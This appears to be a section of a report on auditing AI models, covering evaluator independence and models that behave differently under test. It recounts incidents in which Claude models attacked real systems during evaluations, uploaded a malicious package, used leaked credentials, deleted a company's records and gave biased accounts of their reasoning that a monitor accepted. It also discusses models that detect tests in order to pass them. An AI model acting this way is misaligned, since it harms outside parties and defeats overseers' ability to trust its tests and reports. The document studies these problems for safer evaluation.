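An outside auditor has less reason than the launch team to want a particular answer. But in 2026, developers still chose their own evaluators and sometimes paid them. In September, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although Anthropic thinks the money should come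 from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both backed editorial independence for evaluators, but according to two people familiar with the talks, the companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) explains that the companies feared leaks of trade secrets. Some of the information they want to protect may also be needed to judge a model's risk.

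Two days after that report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive access similar to that of employees and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic also specified that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

METR accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, though the companies give it significant free access to their models. In early 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that each could have withdrawn without anyone announcing it. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, partly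 because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

Some critics think the problem goes beyond individual contracts. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. His test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the evaluator, whatever its staff intend. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that some evaluators have faced attacks for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work.

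Such ties reduce the value of an audit if they make the auditor less likely to report bad news. Suppose the strict-grading auditors suppressed half of their adverse findings, whether correct or not. The audit's sensitivity would fall from 80% to 40% and its specificity would rise from 90% to 95%, so its EVSI would fall from 2.6 to 0.8. If they suppressed about three-quarters of their adverse findings, a developer who trusted their clean reports would do worse than one who never hired them.

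A developer can reduce this risk by agreeing on publication terms and announcing the audit before the work starts, so that outsiders would notice if the results never came out. It could also let someone else choose the auditor. Auditors can help by showing how their conclusions changed. For example, METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of its review of part of an Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on the differences.

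### Models that behave differently under test

The flaw register lists each flaw as though auditing could not change it. This is true of a grading script that rejects correct answers, which will do so whether or not anyone is auditing it. But a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in the test, in the audit and in ordinary use, so the size of the error can depend on how the auditors look for it.

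Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, illustrate the problem with a coding assistant that may or may not have harmful aims. Suppose the chances are even, and a harmful assistant would write insecure code in a random 1% of tasks. If the assistant behaved the same way everywhere, passing 1,000 tests would lower the odds that it was harmful to below 1 in 20,000. Volkswagen's diesel cars, however, contained software that detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. If a harmful assistant could likewise recognise every test and behaved well only then, it would pass all 1,000, as a harmless one would, and the odds would still be even.

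Running more tests of the same kind would not help, and neither would an audit that the model could recognise as easily as the original evaluation. The audit's sensitivity would no longer be fixed, so the developer could not measure it once and reuse the result. Kovařík and colleagues suggest designing tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use, which would make its test behaviour informative again.

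Auditors also need to be careful with a model's own account of its behaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems, apparently because they believed the systems were simulated, as they had written in their reasoning. It later reran Claude Mythos 5 from several points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation and concluded that the model's interpretation of the evidence was biased. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed this incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that no real harm was occurring.

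A developer should suspect this problem if a model behaves differently in artificial and realistic tests, or if its actions do not match its stated reasons. The developer can then recalculate the ranking as if audits that depend on the model's behaviour were worthless. If this would change the release decision, the developer needs other evidence, such as tests of the model's internal workings or records of real use.

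### Benefits outside the release decision

The ranking counts only improvements to the release decision, so it can assign zero value to a check that is clearly worth doing. Anthropic's September 2026 account of the four incidents shows how tests themselves can cause harm. One outside partner built all the tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

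Checking the network connection might not have changed any release decision, but Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of being misconfigured in a way that would cause $50 million of harm. A check that finds 90% of such faults is worth $450,000 in expected harm avoided, even if its result could not improve the release decision (an EVPPI of zero).

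Such a check would not prevent every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test and the model took unauthorised actions online.

Audits can also improve later tests. Anthropic's pre-release testing had given no warning of behaviour this serious, and the company had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such a test, along with safety requirements for outside partners. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the new test really was a simulation.

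Publishing an audit can prompt other developers to look for the same problem. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which encouraged other companies to review their own tests. Anthropic also gave METR wide access for an independent investigation, which could give outsiders better reason to trust Anthropic's account.

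A developer could use vague benefits such as trust to justify almost any audit. It should list these benefits separately from the audit's value for the release decision and identify who would act differently because of the audit. For example, if a regulator would accept a smaller safety margin after an independent audit, the developer can estimate what that is worth. Before running a test, the developer should complete basic checks that prevent it from harming outsiders, rather than weigh those checks against other audits for funding.
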